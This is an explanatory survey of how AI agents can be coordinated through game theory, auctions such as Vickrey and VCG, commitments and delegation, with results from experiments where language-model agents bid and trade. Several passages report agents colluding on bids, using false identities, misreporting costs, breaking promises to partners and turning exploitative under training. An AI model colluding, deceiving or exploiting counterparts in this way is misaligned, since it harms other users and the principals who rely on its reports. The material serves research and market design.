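# Markets, commitments and delegation as ways to coordinate AI agents

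## What makes coordination among AI agents hard

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. It acts for a principal, which may be a person, a firm or another agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that already trade financial assets and advise military commanders. As such systems spread, they will encounter one another, as when two families' assistants try to book the same holiday rooms.

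Agents that work for different principals can each do their job well and still produce a result that is bad for all of them. Markets, commitments and delegation can help prevent this. A market allocates tasks and resources by price. A commitment restricts an agent's later actions in a way that others can rely on. Delegation means giving a task or decision to another agent under set limits. People used all three long before computers. Much of the theory comes from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

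More coordination is not always better. When sellers' agents jointly keep prices high, which economists call collusion, they coordinate well but at their customers' expense.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example of the problem is a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below. Player A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better for the player who receives them.

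| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For example, agents A and B could work for two delivery firms, and each could share a feed of live traffic data with the other. Each agent starts with a payoff of 1. Sharing lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If both share, each ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If only B shares, A ends with 1 + 2 = 3 and B with 1 − 1 = 0. If neither shares, both stay at 1.

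If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting; if B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. In general, action *a* strictly dominates action *a′* for player *i* if *u*ᵢ(*a*, *a*₋ᵢ) > *u*ᵢ(*a′*, *a*₋ᵢ) for every *a*₋ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff and *a*₋ᵢ is what the others do. The game is symmetric, so B reasons the same way, and both defect and get 1.

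Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single party gains by changing its own. A player who switches alone from defecting to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone to defecting rises from 2 to 3. Yet both players would be better off moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2). That move would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

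A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user decide later and cancel the rest. This suits the user, but if every assistant does it, restaurants look fully booked when they are half empty. Tewolde and colleagues tested current language models in one-shot social dilemmas, and the models defected throughout.

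### How loyal agents fail together

Much AI safety research concerns whether an agent does what its user wants. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "vertical" problem and distinguishes it from the "horizontal" problem between parties whose interests each count. An agent that does what its user wants may still fail to coordinate with other agents.

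AI agents can coordinate badly even when each shares its user's preferences exactly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) illustrates this with two self-driving cars, each choosing between the autobahn, worth 6 to its passenger, and the beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers the value for each passenger to 3 on the autobahn or 0 on the beachfront. The autobahn is therefore the better choice for each car whatever the other does: it yields 3 rather than 2 if the other car is there, and 6 rather than 0 if it isn't. Both cars take it and the passengers get a total of 6, although one car on each road would have produced 8. Greater loyalty to the passengers would not help, because a more loyal car would choose the autobahn more reliably.

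The split alone lowers the payoff of the passenger on the beachfront from 3 to 2, so it is not a Pareto improvement. If the payoffs are in money, the passenger on the autobahn can make it one by paying the beachfront passenger 2, which leaves both with 4.

Sourbut and colleagues measure how far the average payoff falls short of the best attainable, as a share of the range from every player's worst outcome to every player's best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the best attainable average is 2, the equilibrium gives 1 and the range runs from 0 to 3, so the loss is a third. They prove that this share can be arbitrarily close to 100 percent in two-player, two-action games with only one equilibrium, even when each agent is perfectly loyal and competent. For example, if the payoffs 2, 3, 1 and 0 are changed to 99, 100, 1 and 0, each player still gains one point by defecting, whatever the other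 does, but together they lose 98 percent of the range.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that smarter agents will not necessarily cooperate better, even though cooperation is useful and training might be expected to teach it. Cooperation and good bargaining are skills distinct from general competence, and intelligent humans have kept fighting wars. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, greater intelligence can even work against cooperation, because a better reasoner is more likely to see that defecting is the dominant action.

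### Three causes of failure

Conflicting interests are the obvious reason coordination is hard, but interests rarely conflict completely. Dafoe and colleagues point to a classification of the simplest games, those with two players and two actions each. There are 144 such games when they are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Most conflicts therefore leave room for both sides to gain, but agents do not always achieve this. In a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even the best models of that time kept the resource from collapse in only 54 percent of cases.

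A well-known line of work in political science, which Dafoe and colleagues take up, holds that rational parties miss out on a shared gain either because they lack information or because they cannot make believable promises. On this view, conflicting interests make the failure possible, and one of these two problems causes it.

Private information can prevent mutually beneficial deals because those who hold it have reason to misreport it. Suppose two agents are bargaining over a used machine that is worth 100 to the buyer. The seller's minimum price is equally likely to be 20 or 80, and only the seller's agent knows which. If the buyer's agent makes a single offer of 80, it always gets the machine and gains 20. If it offers 20, it gets the machine half the time and gains 80, which is 40 on average. So it offers 20, and half the time there is no sale, even though a price of 90 would have left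 each side 10 better off. The seller's agent can't solve this by announcing its minimum, because it would say 80 even if the minimum were 20. Hammond and colleagues conclude that such failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not fix them.

Private information can also make coordination fail when no agent has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, on the American rule of pulling to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian rule of pulling to the left. Each copy drove well under its own country's rule, but neither was told the other's rule. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two untrained copies.

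The third cause is that agents can't trust each other's promises. The Prisoner's Dilemma isolates this problem because both players know the game fully and can talk for as long as they like. Even if A keeps a promise to cooperate, B gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating, and A knows this. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), the parties need a device that either restricts their actions or penalises them for breaking their word.

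Agents can also fail to coordinate through incompetence, which this scheme leaves out because it assumes rational players. *CooperBench* (2026) examined how coding agents built on five models failed when they had to work together. The agents left out key information, did not do what they had told their partners they would do, and misjudged what their partners were doing. Better incentives might not have prevented these failures, and newer models may do better even without them.

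### What each tool is for

Markets mainly deal with conflicting interests. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two assistants try to book the same holiday lodging for the same dates. One user cares a great deal about the beach, the other somewhat less. The assistants bid, and the winner pays the assistant whose user cares less for giving way. That assistant can later spend the money on a request that matters more to its own user. The users' interests still conflict, but the losing side has a reason to accept the outcome. The bids also reveal some private information about how much each user wants the lodging, though an agent may well understate this in the hope of a lower price. The market also depends on the payment arriving, which it does not itself ensure.

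Commitments address the problem of promises that nobody can trust. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, a driver blocks the lane while waiting for a parked car to pull out. The driver would gladly let the cars behind go past, but one of them might take the space. If those drivers could bind themselves not to take it, everyone would be better off. A commitment's terms matter as much as its strength. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if A binds itself to cooperate unconditionally, B defects and gets 3. If A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

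Delegation covers two arrangements that are easy to confuse. In the more familiar one, a delegator gives a task to a worker, which is supposed to serve only the delegator. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that needs a physical job done somewhere and pays a nearby robot for its time and energy. This eases the problem of private information, because the work goes to whoever has the local knowledge, position or skill. But it also creates new private information, because the worker knows how carefully it did the job and the delegator often does not.

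In the other arrangement, several parties can hand their decisions to a mediator, a third party that acts for them according to a published plan. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to drivers letting a navigation system choose their route. In the two-car example, if both passengers hand over the choice, the app might send one car down each road and toss a coin to decide which goes where. Each passenger then expects (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. If only one hands it over, the app sends that car down the autobahn and the other passenger gets at most 3, so both do well to join. A mediator deals with both conflicting interests and untrustworthy promises, because the passengers have to trust the app but not each other.

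### A central planner, or more cooperative agents

The simplest alternative is to put one planner in charge of all the agents. A planner that controls both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can just pick mutual cooperation. This is often the sensible choice when one principal owns all the agents, as with the robots in a single warehouse. But Hammond and colleagues list reasons why even a single owner may want separate agents: the work is spread out in space, one controller would be too complex, or the owner wants the other agents to keep working if one fails.

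A planner needs authority over every agent, knowledge of the situation and of what each principal wants, and a way of weighing one principal against another that they all accept. Authority is hard to get when the agents belong to rival firms. Tomašev and colleagues observe that when many users and organisations control the agents, there may be no single party that can see the state of the whole system. The planner can ask, but then it has the same problem as the buyer above, whose seller always says 80. A planner can instead set the rules and leave the choices to the agents, as a city does when it charges for driving at rush hour. This requires less knowledge and authority, and it is already close to a market.

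The other alternative is to train agents to be cooperative. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for outcomes that score well, tends to do the opposite. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models which started out cooperative became opportunistic under such training, to the point where they could exploit even advanced models. The same paper adapted Advantage Alignment, one of a family of methods in which an agent's training takes account of how the other player learns. In three two-player dilemmas, the resulting agents earned higher joint payoffs, and greedy opponents could not easily exploit them. This is a real advance, because early in the same year Hammond and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet applied such ideas to language-model agents.

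Resistance to exploitation matters because few principals would knowingly deploy an agent that others can exploit. But someone has to choose to train agents this way. Tewolde and colleagues object that prompts and training for cooperation depend on the goodwill of users and model providers, which a firm that profits from a ruthless negotiator may lack. Making agents' preferences more similar may also help less than it seems. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which the agents' preferences come ever closer to being identical, yet the only equilibrium still wastes nearly all the possible gains.

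## How auctions and task markets work among agents

Computer scientists used bids and contracts to divide work among machines decades before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) deals with a network of computers that has no central controller, so a computer with a task to hand over has to find another that is free and suited to it. The protocol matches them much as firms put work out to tender, and task markets for AI agents still follow similar steps.

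### The Contract Net protocol

Smith's example is a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Computer 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it needs others to collect them. It becomes the manager of this task and broadcasts an announcement, which briefly describes the task and gives the manager's position. The announcement limits bidding to computers that have a sensor and are in a certain area, lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline.

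Each computer that qualifies ranks the announcements it has received and, when it is free, bids on the best one. In the traffic network, the best announcement comes from the nearest manager, because distance makes communication harder. A computer therefore waits until just before the deadline in case a closer manager sends an announcement. Computer 42 then sends a bid with its position and a list of its three sensors.

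The manager ranks the bids and picks a group of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It awards computer 42 a contract to use two of its three sensors. The contractor does the work and reports back, and the manager monitors the work and processes the results. A contractor can also split its task, announce the parts and manage contractors of its own, so one computer is often a manager and a contractor at the same time.

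In this example, each bid describes what a computer can do but gives no price, and the manager accepts it as true. That is reasonable when one designer builds the whole network, since computer 42 gains nothing by claiming a sensor it doesn't have. But an agent that works for another principal might exaggerate its skills to get the job, or its costs to get more money.

### Adding prices

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed in 1988 that programs should buy and sell processor time, storage and each other's services. They called such systems "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace. A program with an urgent task can outbid one whose task can wait, and no central scheduler needs information about why the task is urgent.

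In 1993 Michael Wellman published a method he called market-oriented programming. The programmer describes a problem, such as moving goods through a transport network, as an artificial economy. Software adjusts the prices until supply matches demand, and the resulting trades are the solution. For example, suppose 10 hours of computing are for sale. If the agents together want 14 hours at a price of 1 per hour, the price rises. If they want 10 hours at a price of 2, the price stops rising, and the hours go to uses worth at least 2 per hour.

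This works well if every agent takes the price as given, which is realistic when there are many of them. If only three agents can do a job, each can change the price by misreporting its costs. The auction rules then have to give agents a reason to report their costs honestly.

### Why a second-price rule rewards honest bids

Suppose three agents could do a job at costs of 4, 6 and 9, and each knows only its own cost. If the principal pays the lowest bidder its bid, an agent that bids its true cost makes no profit. The cheapest agent would like to bid just under 6, but it has to guess what the others will bid. If it guesses wrongly and bids 7, the agent with a cost of 6 can take the job by bidding 6.50. The job then uses resources worth 6 instead of 4.

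In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey (1961) proposed setting the price at the second-best bid instead, which for a job is the second-lowest. If all three agents bid their costs, the one with the lowest cost wins, receives 6 and makes a profit of 2.

To see why honest bidding is best, let *c* be an agent's cost, *b* its bid and *m* the lowest bid from anyone else. The agent earns *m* − *c* if *b* is below *m*, and nothing if *b* is above it. Its bid decides whether it wins but not what it receives. It does best by winning when *m* is greater than *c* and losing when *m* is less than *c*, and bidding exactly *c* achieves both. If the agent with a cost of 4 bids 7, it misses a job that would have earned it 2. If the agent with a cost of 6 bids 3, it wins but receives only 4, which is 2 less than its cost.

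Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) states as a theorem that bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. "Dominant" is slightly weaker here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because no other bid ever does better but some do equally well. Agents therefore don't need to predict their rivals.

The principal pays 6 for a job that costs 4, but if it paid winners their own bids, the agent with the lowest cost would try to get nearly 6 anyway. Vickrey argued that the rule could improve the allocation while hurting the party running the auction less than one might expect. The rule makes agents honest about their costs, but it does not make the winner work carefully after the award.

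### Several items at once

Auctions are harder to design when several things are for sale and some bidders want a combination. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule extends the second-price idea to this case. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and then charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. The payment is

*p*ᵢ = *W*₋ᵢ − (*W* − *v*ᵢ)

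where *W* is the highest total value the bidders can reach together, *v*ᵢ is the value that winner *i* reports for what it gets, and *W*₋ᵢ is the highest total if *i* had stayed away.

For example, two machines are for sale. Agent A values the pair at 10 and has no use for just one. B and C each want one machine and value it at 6. B and C win because giving them one each produces a total value of 12, compared with 10 if A gets both. Without B, A would get both machines, and the total value to A and C would be 10. With B, that total falls to C's 6, so B pays the difference of 4. C pays 4 for the same reason, and B and C each gain 2.

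Honest bidding is again a dominant strategy. B's gain is the true value of what it receives minus its payment. By the payment formula, this equals B's true value plus the values the others report, minus *W*₋ᵢ. B's bid has no effect on *W*₋ᵢ, so B wants the rest of the sum to be as large as possible. The VCG rule maximises that sum if B reports its true value.

This argument covers one bidder acting alone. Suppose that a machine is worth only 2 to B and 2 to C. With honest bids, A gets both machines and pays 4. But if B and C both bid 10, their total of 20 beats A's 10, and they get one machine each. The other bidders' highest total without B would be 10, and with B it is still 10, from C's bid, so B pays nothing. By the same calculation, C pays nothing either. The true value produced falls from 10 to 4.

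B could not do this alone. If it bid 10 while C honestly bid 2, B would win but pay 10 − 2 = 8 for something worth 2. If C also bids 10, B pays nothing, so it has nothing to gain by breaking their agreement.

An agent doesn't need a partner if it can bid under two names, which economists call false-name bidding. Suppose an agent values the pair of machines at 4. Under its own name, it loses to A. If it opens two accounts and bids 10 for one machine through each, it gets both for free. A milder version also saves money. An agent that values the pair at 12 would pay 10 under one name, but only 8 in total if it bids 6 for one machine under each of two names. This is a particular problem in markets of software agents, where creating a second identity may only require opening another account. The market has to link every bidder to a verified principal, or at least make new identities expensive.

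Bidding under false names doesn't help an agent in the auction for a single job. If the agent with a cost of 4 also bids 5 under another name, that bid becomes the second-lowest, and the agent is paid 5 instead of 6.

The seller can earn nothing under VCG even when everyone bids honestly. If B and C each truly value one machine at 10, they pay nothing, as in the example with false bids. Without C, A and B would have tied at 10 and the winner would have paid 10, so the extra bidder reduced the seller's revenue from 10 to zero.

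VCG also requires a lot of computation. With 20 different machines there are over a million possible packages, and finding the best way to divide the machines can take too long. An approximate answer may not be good enough, because the guarantee of honesty depends on finding the exact optimum (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *IEMAS*).

### One buyer and one seller

Even a deal between two agents has a limit that no auction design can remove. Suppose that a buyer's value and a seller's cost can each be anything from 0 to 100, and each agent knows only its own figure. A trade is worthwhile if the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can meet all of the following conditions:

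- the two trade whenever it is worthwhile;
- honest reporting is an equilibrium;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody from outside adds money.

The theorem assumes that the two private figures are independent and that their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.

Under the VCG rule, the buyer can pay less than the seller receives. If the buyer's value is 70 and the seller's cost is 40, the buyer pays 40, the lowest value at which it would still have bought the item. The seller receives 70, the highest cost at which it would still have sold it. Someone else has to supply the difference of 30, which is the whole gain from the trade.

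Without that subsidy, both sides have a reason to misreport. The buyer might claim a value of 50 and the seller a cost of 60, which would prevent a trade worth 30. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best mechanism lets them trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. It captures about 84 percent of the possible gains.

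Smarter agents or a better negotiation protocol can't recover the rest, as long as the figures stay private and both sides are free to walk away. But the theorem doesn't cover every failed deal. In the earlier used-machine example, a fixed price would have worked every time, and the deal failed only because the buyer could name its own price. The loss shrinks when there are many buyers and sellers, because each has less influence on the price. This is a reason to bring agents together in one large market instead of letting them bargain in pairs.

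### Trusting the auctioneer

Bidders also have to trust whoever runs the auction. In the example with costs of 4, 6 and 9, the principal sees all the sealed bids. It could tell the winner that the next bid was 4.10 and pay that instead of 6. The winner sees only its own bid, so it can't detect the lie. An agent that expects to be cheated will stop bidding its true cost.

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder would notice. They studied a standard class of auctions that maximise the seller's revenue, and found that a sealed-bid auction in this class can't both be credible and make honest bidding a dominant strategy. If winners pay their own bids, they can check the price, but bidders have to guess what their rivals will do.

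An open auction can have both properties, although it takes more rounds of communication. For a job, the auctioneer starts with a high price and lowers it in steps. The agent with a cost of 9 drops out at 9 and the agent with a cost of 6 drops out at 6, so the cheapest agent gets the job for 6. Each agent does best by staying in until the price reaches its cost. If the auctioneer secretly keeps lowering the price after the others have left, it risks losing the last agent too.

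An honest bid can also hurt an agent later. If the agent with a cost of 6 is the only one available next week, an auctioneer that remembers its losing bid can offer it 6.10 and no more. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, argue that software could solve this by provably deleting losing bids. The program would run in a trusted execution environment, hardware that shields a program even from the machine's owner and lets outsiders, such as the bidders, check which code is running.

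The same check could stop the auctioneer from lying about the second price. The auctioneer might still enter a fake bid, but it would have to do so without seeing the other bids. If the fake bid were too low, it would win and leave the auctioneer without a contractor. Schlegel and Sun's argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that researchers have broken into such hardware, for example by observing its memory access patterns.

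### Giving every agent the same budget

An auction for real money favours richer users. Tomašev and colleagues discuss giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to spend on shared resources such as computing power, datasets or a place at the front of a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing up an island by bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. The result passes Dworkin's test of fairness, the envy test, if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle, including any unspent currency, to their own.

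Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 credits each, and their agents bid for 10 hours of computing and 10 priority slots. Ann mainly wants computing and Ben mainly wants slots. At a price of 10 credits for each hour and each slot, Ann's agent buys all the hours and Ben's buys all the slots. Neither user would want to swap, so the allocation is envy-free. Giving each of them half of everything would also be envy-free, but both would be worse off.

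Tomašev and colleagues recognise that equal budgets may not produce equal chances, because a more capable agent may bid more skilfully or get more out of the same resources. They cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. The envy test compares what people receive, not what their agents do with it, so it can miss part of this problem. Suppose Ann's agent gets twice as much done in an hour as Ben's would. Ben may still prefer his slots to Ann's hours, since his agent would make poor use of them.

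The scheme also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them. Participants need an agent that understands their wishes well enough to judge how much each is worth to them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that high bids might need the user's approval.

The special currency also makes it harder for agents to decide what to bid. The argument for honest bidding in a second-price auction calculates a bidder's gain as value minus price, which assumes that the bidder has other uses for its money. Credits that only work in these auctions are worth whatever they can buy later, so an agent has to predict future prices before it knows what to bid today. More capable agents may also be better at making these predictions.

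### Do language-model agents know what to bid?

An agent can't bid its true cost if it doesn't know what that is. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) begins by explaining why this knowledge would be valuable, using a model with a cheap agent and an expensive one. Suppose a principal gains 10 if a task gets done. The cheap agent costs 1 per attempt and can solve half of all tasks. The expensive agent costs 3 per attempt and can solve 80 percent of the tasks the cheap agent can solve and 80 percent of those it can't.

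If the principal always uses the expensive agent, it gains 8 − 3 = 5 on average. If it always uses the cheap one, it gains 5 − 1 = 4. Using both every time solves 90 percent of tasks but costs 4, which again leaves 5. Suppose instead that each agent knows in advance whether it can solve a task and bids only if it can. The cheap agent gets the half of the tasks it can solve, the expensive agent gets those that only it can solve, and neither attempts the rest. The average gain is then 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 7 = 7.3.

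Fradkin and Krishnan then tested whether six models released in 2025 had this kind of self-knowledge. The tasks were 93 real software problems. Before trying each one, a model estimated its chance of success and how many tokens it would use, tokens being the units of text by which providers charge. A formula turned these estimates into the lowest payment at which the model would expect to break even:

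*b* = (cost + 2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

Here *p* is the stated chance of success and 2 is the $2 penalty for failing. Each model then bid alone in simulated second-price auctions against a random maximum price between $0 and $1.

| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
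| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions because the formula produces much higher bids for less confident models. If an attempt costs $0.10, a model that estimates a 93 percent chance of success bids about $0.26. One that estimates 63 percent bids about $1.33, which is above the highest possible price. GPT-5.2 therefore earned less than a cent per task. It would have earned about 39 cents if it had predicted perfectly which tasks it could solve. The models also badly underestimated their token use. Gemini predicted about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

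Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live version in which the six models bid for 50 of the tasks. If the winner failed, another model got a second attempt. The models solved 29 tasks this way, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone with the same tools and two attempts. Fradkin and Krishnan then replaced the auction with a single model that assigned all the tasks. Under this central planner, the models solved 27 tasks, compared with 23 in a rerun of the auction.

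The two runs of the same auction differ by six tasks, which is more than the gap between the auction and either alternative, so the experiment can't show which method is best. Fradkin and Krishnan suspect that the original gain came from using several different models rather than from the bidding. The tools made a bigger difference, as GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the tasks when it could run tests and revise its work.

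Fradkin and Krishnan told each model how often it had succeeded on other tasks. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual 79 percent, but average profits in the simulated auctions did not improve. To bid well, a model also has to predict which tasks it will fail.

### Auctions that correct or replace the agent's own estimate

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, have software correct the agents' estimates before the auction. A planner splits a question into steps, and each model states how confident it is that it can do each step. The software adjusts this figure according to how reliable such statements were on earlier test questions. The step goes to the model with the highest score:

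score = *p*^γ − β × *C*

Here, *p* is the corrected confidence and *C* combines the model's price and slowness on a scale from 0 to 1. The number β sets how much *C* matters, and γ, which is at most 1, makes small differences between high confidence levels count for less.

On 2,000 questions from a broad knowledge test, this auction between two models got 71.9 percent right, compared with 68.1 percent for the stronger model alone. On a mathematics competition the gain was about one problem out of 30, which could be due to chance. There was almost no gain on scientific programming, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the correction was trained on a different kind of programming. They still argue that an auction needs such a correction, because without it the auction may give crucial steps to models that are confident but not capable enough.

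In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each agent bids with a short plan for the task instead of an estimate of how likely it is to succeed. All the agents, including the plan's author, rate the plan from 0 to 5. A scoring rule combines these ratings with the plan's length, a statistical measure of how informative it is, and the agent's price. Longer plans count as more expensive because they tend to lead to longer work. Cheaper agents that lose can look at plans that won and lost similar past auctions, and then submit a better one.

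The four agents used different sizes of the same model. The smallest did about 90 percent as well as the largest on the easiest tasks but only about 21 percent as well on the hardest, so there was much to gain from choosing the right agent for each task. Compared with always using the largest agent, the auction raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on search tasks and 2.7 points on coding. It also cut costs by 35 percent and sent 52 percent less work to the largest agent. Running the auction accounted for under 1 percent of the total computing cost.

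These results are better than Fradkin and Krishnan's, but the agents had no stake in who won. If they worked for rival firms, each would have a reason to underrate the others' plans. Fradkin and Krishnan don't count this method as a real market, because the agents don't name prices and no payment rule rewards honesty.

Liu and colleagues use VCG payments in a system where clients bid for the services of language-model agents, and a central hub predicts how well, how fast and how cheaply each agent would handle each request. They prove that clients do best by reporting honestly and that the payments always cover the agents' costs. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite because the proof assumes that only the clients have private information. It treats the agents' costs as known, since the hub measures how many tokens they use. The proof also assumes that everyone trusts the hub.

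In tests on multi-turn conversations, Liu and colleagues report that their method cost about 35 percent less than the next-cheapest one. But their results include a method cheaper than the one behind that figure, which reduces the saving to about 27 percent. On a second set of conversations, a competing method cost slightly less than theirs.

Much of the saving comes from sending follow-up questions to the agent that already has the conversation in memory, so it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text. On the first set of conversations, the system could reuse 80 percent of this text, versus at most 53 percent for the other methods. A central scheduler could do the same without charging anyone, so the lower costs are not evidence for VCG pricing. The payments matter when clients compete for the same agents and could gain by exaggerating how much they need them. In a simulation of 100 auctions,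 honest bidders earned more than those that bid too high, too low or at random.

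## What language-model agents did when they traded

In most shopping, a buyer has to find sellers, ask questions, haggle and decide when to stop looking, rather than bid in an auction. In two experiments, language-model agents did all of this for both buyers and sellers. Microsoft used invented customers and businesses, so its researchers could calculate the best possible result and measure how far the agents fell short of it. Anthropic used its own employees and their belongings, so nobody could calculate the best possible result, but the participants could say what they thought of their deals.

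### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which every customer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent. The assistants search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive priced offers and pay. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

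One customer, for example, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Search results show only names and descriptions, so the assistant has to ask about the rest. Bansal and colleagues score each purchase with the formula

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what the customer would gain from having the whole request met, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets all of it and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22. An assistant that pays $10 at a suitable restaurant earns its customer 22 − 10 = 12. If the restaurant turns out to have no live music, the score is 0 − 10 = −10.

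Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores. The measure is harsh, because most people would get some pleasure from flautas without a band. It also leaves out what businesses gain, so an extra $2 paid to a restaurant counts as a loss.

In the realistic version of the market, the assistant writes its own search query and pages through lists of ten results. The stronger models did better there than a simple rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores amenities. In the version Bansal and colleagues call perfect search, the assistant starts with the three businesses that fit best, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. Microsoft's web article *Magentic Marketplace*, which has the same title as their paper, instead lists GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet as near-optimal. Some models could therefore question a few good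 candidates and choose well among them, but they did worse when they had to find the candidates themselves.

Longer lists of results made this worse. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. According to Microsoft, total welfare with Sonnet 4 fell from about 1,800 to 600, when the best possible was about 2,200. GPT-4o lost little, but it started at only about 1,550. GPT-4.1 did best with the long list, at about 1,700.

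Most models contacted only a few businesses even when the list was longer, although an agent can write to a hundred restaurants without getting tired. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to more businesses as the list grew, but its total still fell by about a fifth. Bansal and colleagues suggest that messages from unsuitable businesses fill up the text a model has to keep track of. These messages also make it more likely that the first offers to arrive are bad, and the assistants rarely waited for a second offer.

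### Taking the first offer

Microsoft gives the following shares for how often an assistant accepted the first, second or third offer it received.

| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

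GPT-4.1 hired the first contractor to answer 60 percent of the time, the lowest share that Bansal and colleagues found. They describe the advantage of answering first as 10- to 30-fold, but here it was 4.5-fold. All the shares in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, so each model may have made only about 15 purchases. That many is enough to establish such a strong preference, but not to rank the models.

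The order of the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses were listed, the stronger models chose each about equally often, while the small Qwen3-4B favoured the last one. If the businesses in the first-offer test were also identical, an assistant lost nothing by taking the first offer. The test would then show that assistants don't wait for more offers, but not that they would reject a better offer they had already received.

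An agent that accepts the first offer it receives pays more on average when offers differ. Suppose three restaurants each quote a price that is equally likely to be anything from $8 to $12. An assistant that takes the first quote pays $10 on average, while one that waits for all three and takes the lowest pays $9. Accepting the first quote also weakens price competition, because restaurants then win orders by replying faster rather than by cutting prices.

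Market rules could prevent much of this. A marketplace could set a deadline for offers, as managers do in the Contract Net protocol, and deliver them all together once it passes. It should also shuffle them, because *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers strongly favour whatever comes first in a list.

Nobody appears to have repeated Microsoft's first-offer test with newer models, so it isn't clear whether they are more patient. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a similar habit in a seller's agent and a way to train it out. Before training, the agent favored the highest opening bid rather than the earliest, but it too stopped looking before it knew what the other buyers would pay. When three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50, it pursued the highest bidder, whose budget was $25.40, and ignored the other two, one of whom had a budget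 of $40.11. After reinforcement learning, the agent started by quoting the list price of $34.99 to every buyer to see who would move. In one such run, a buyer responded by raising its bid from $10.45 to $18.00.

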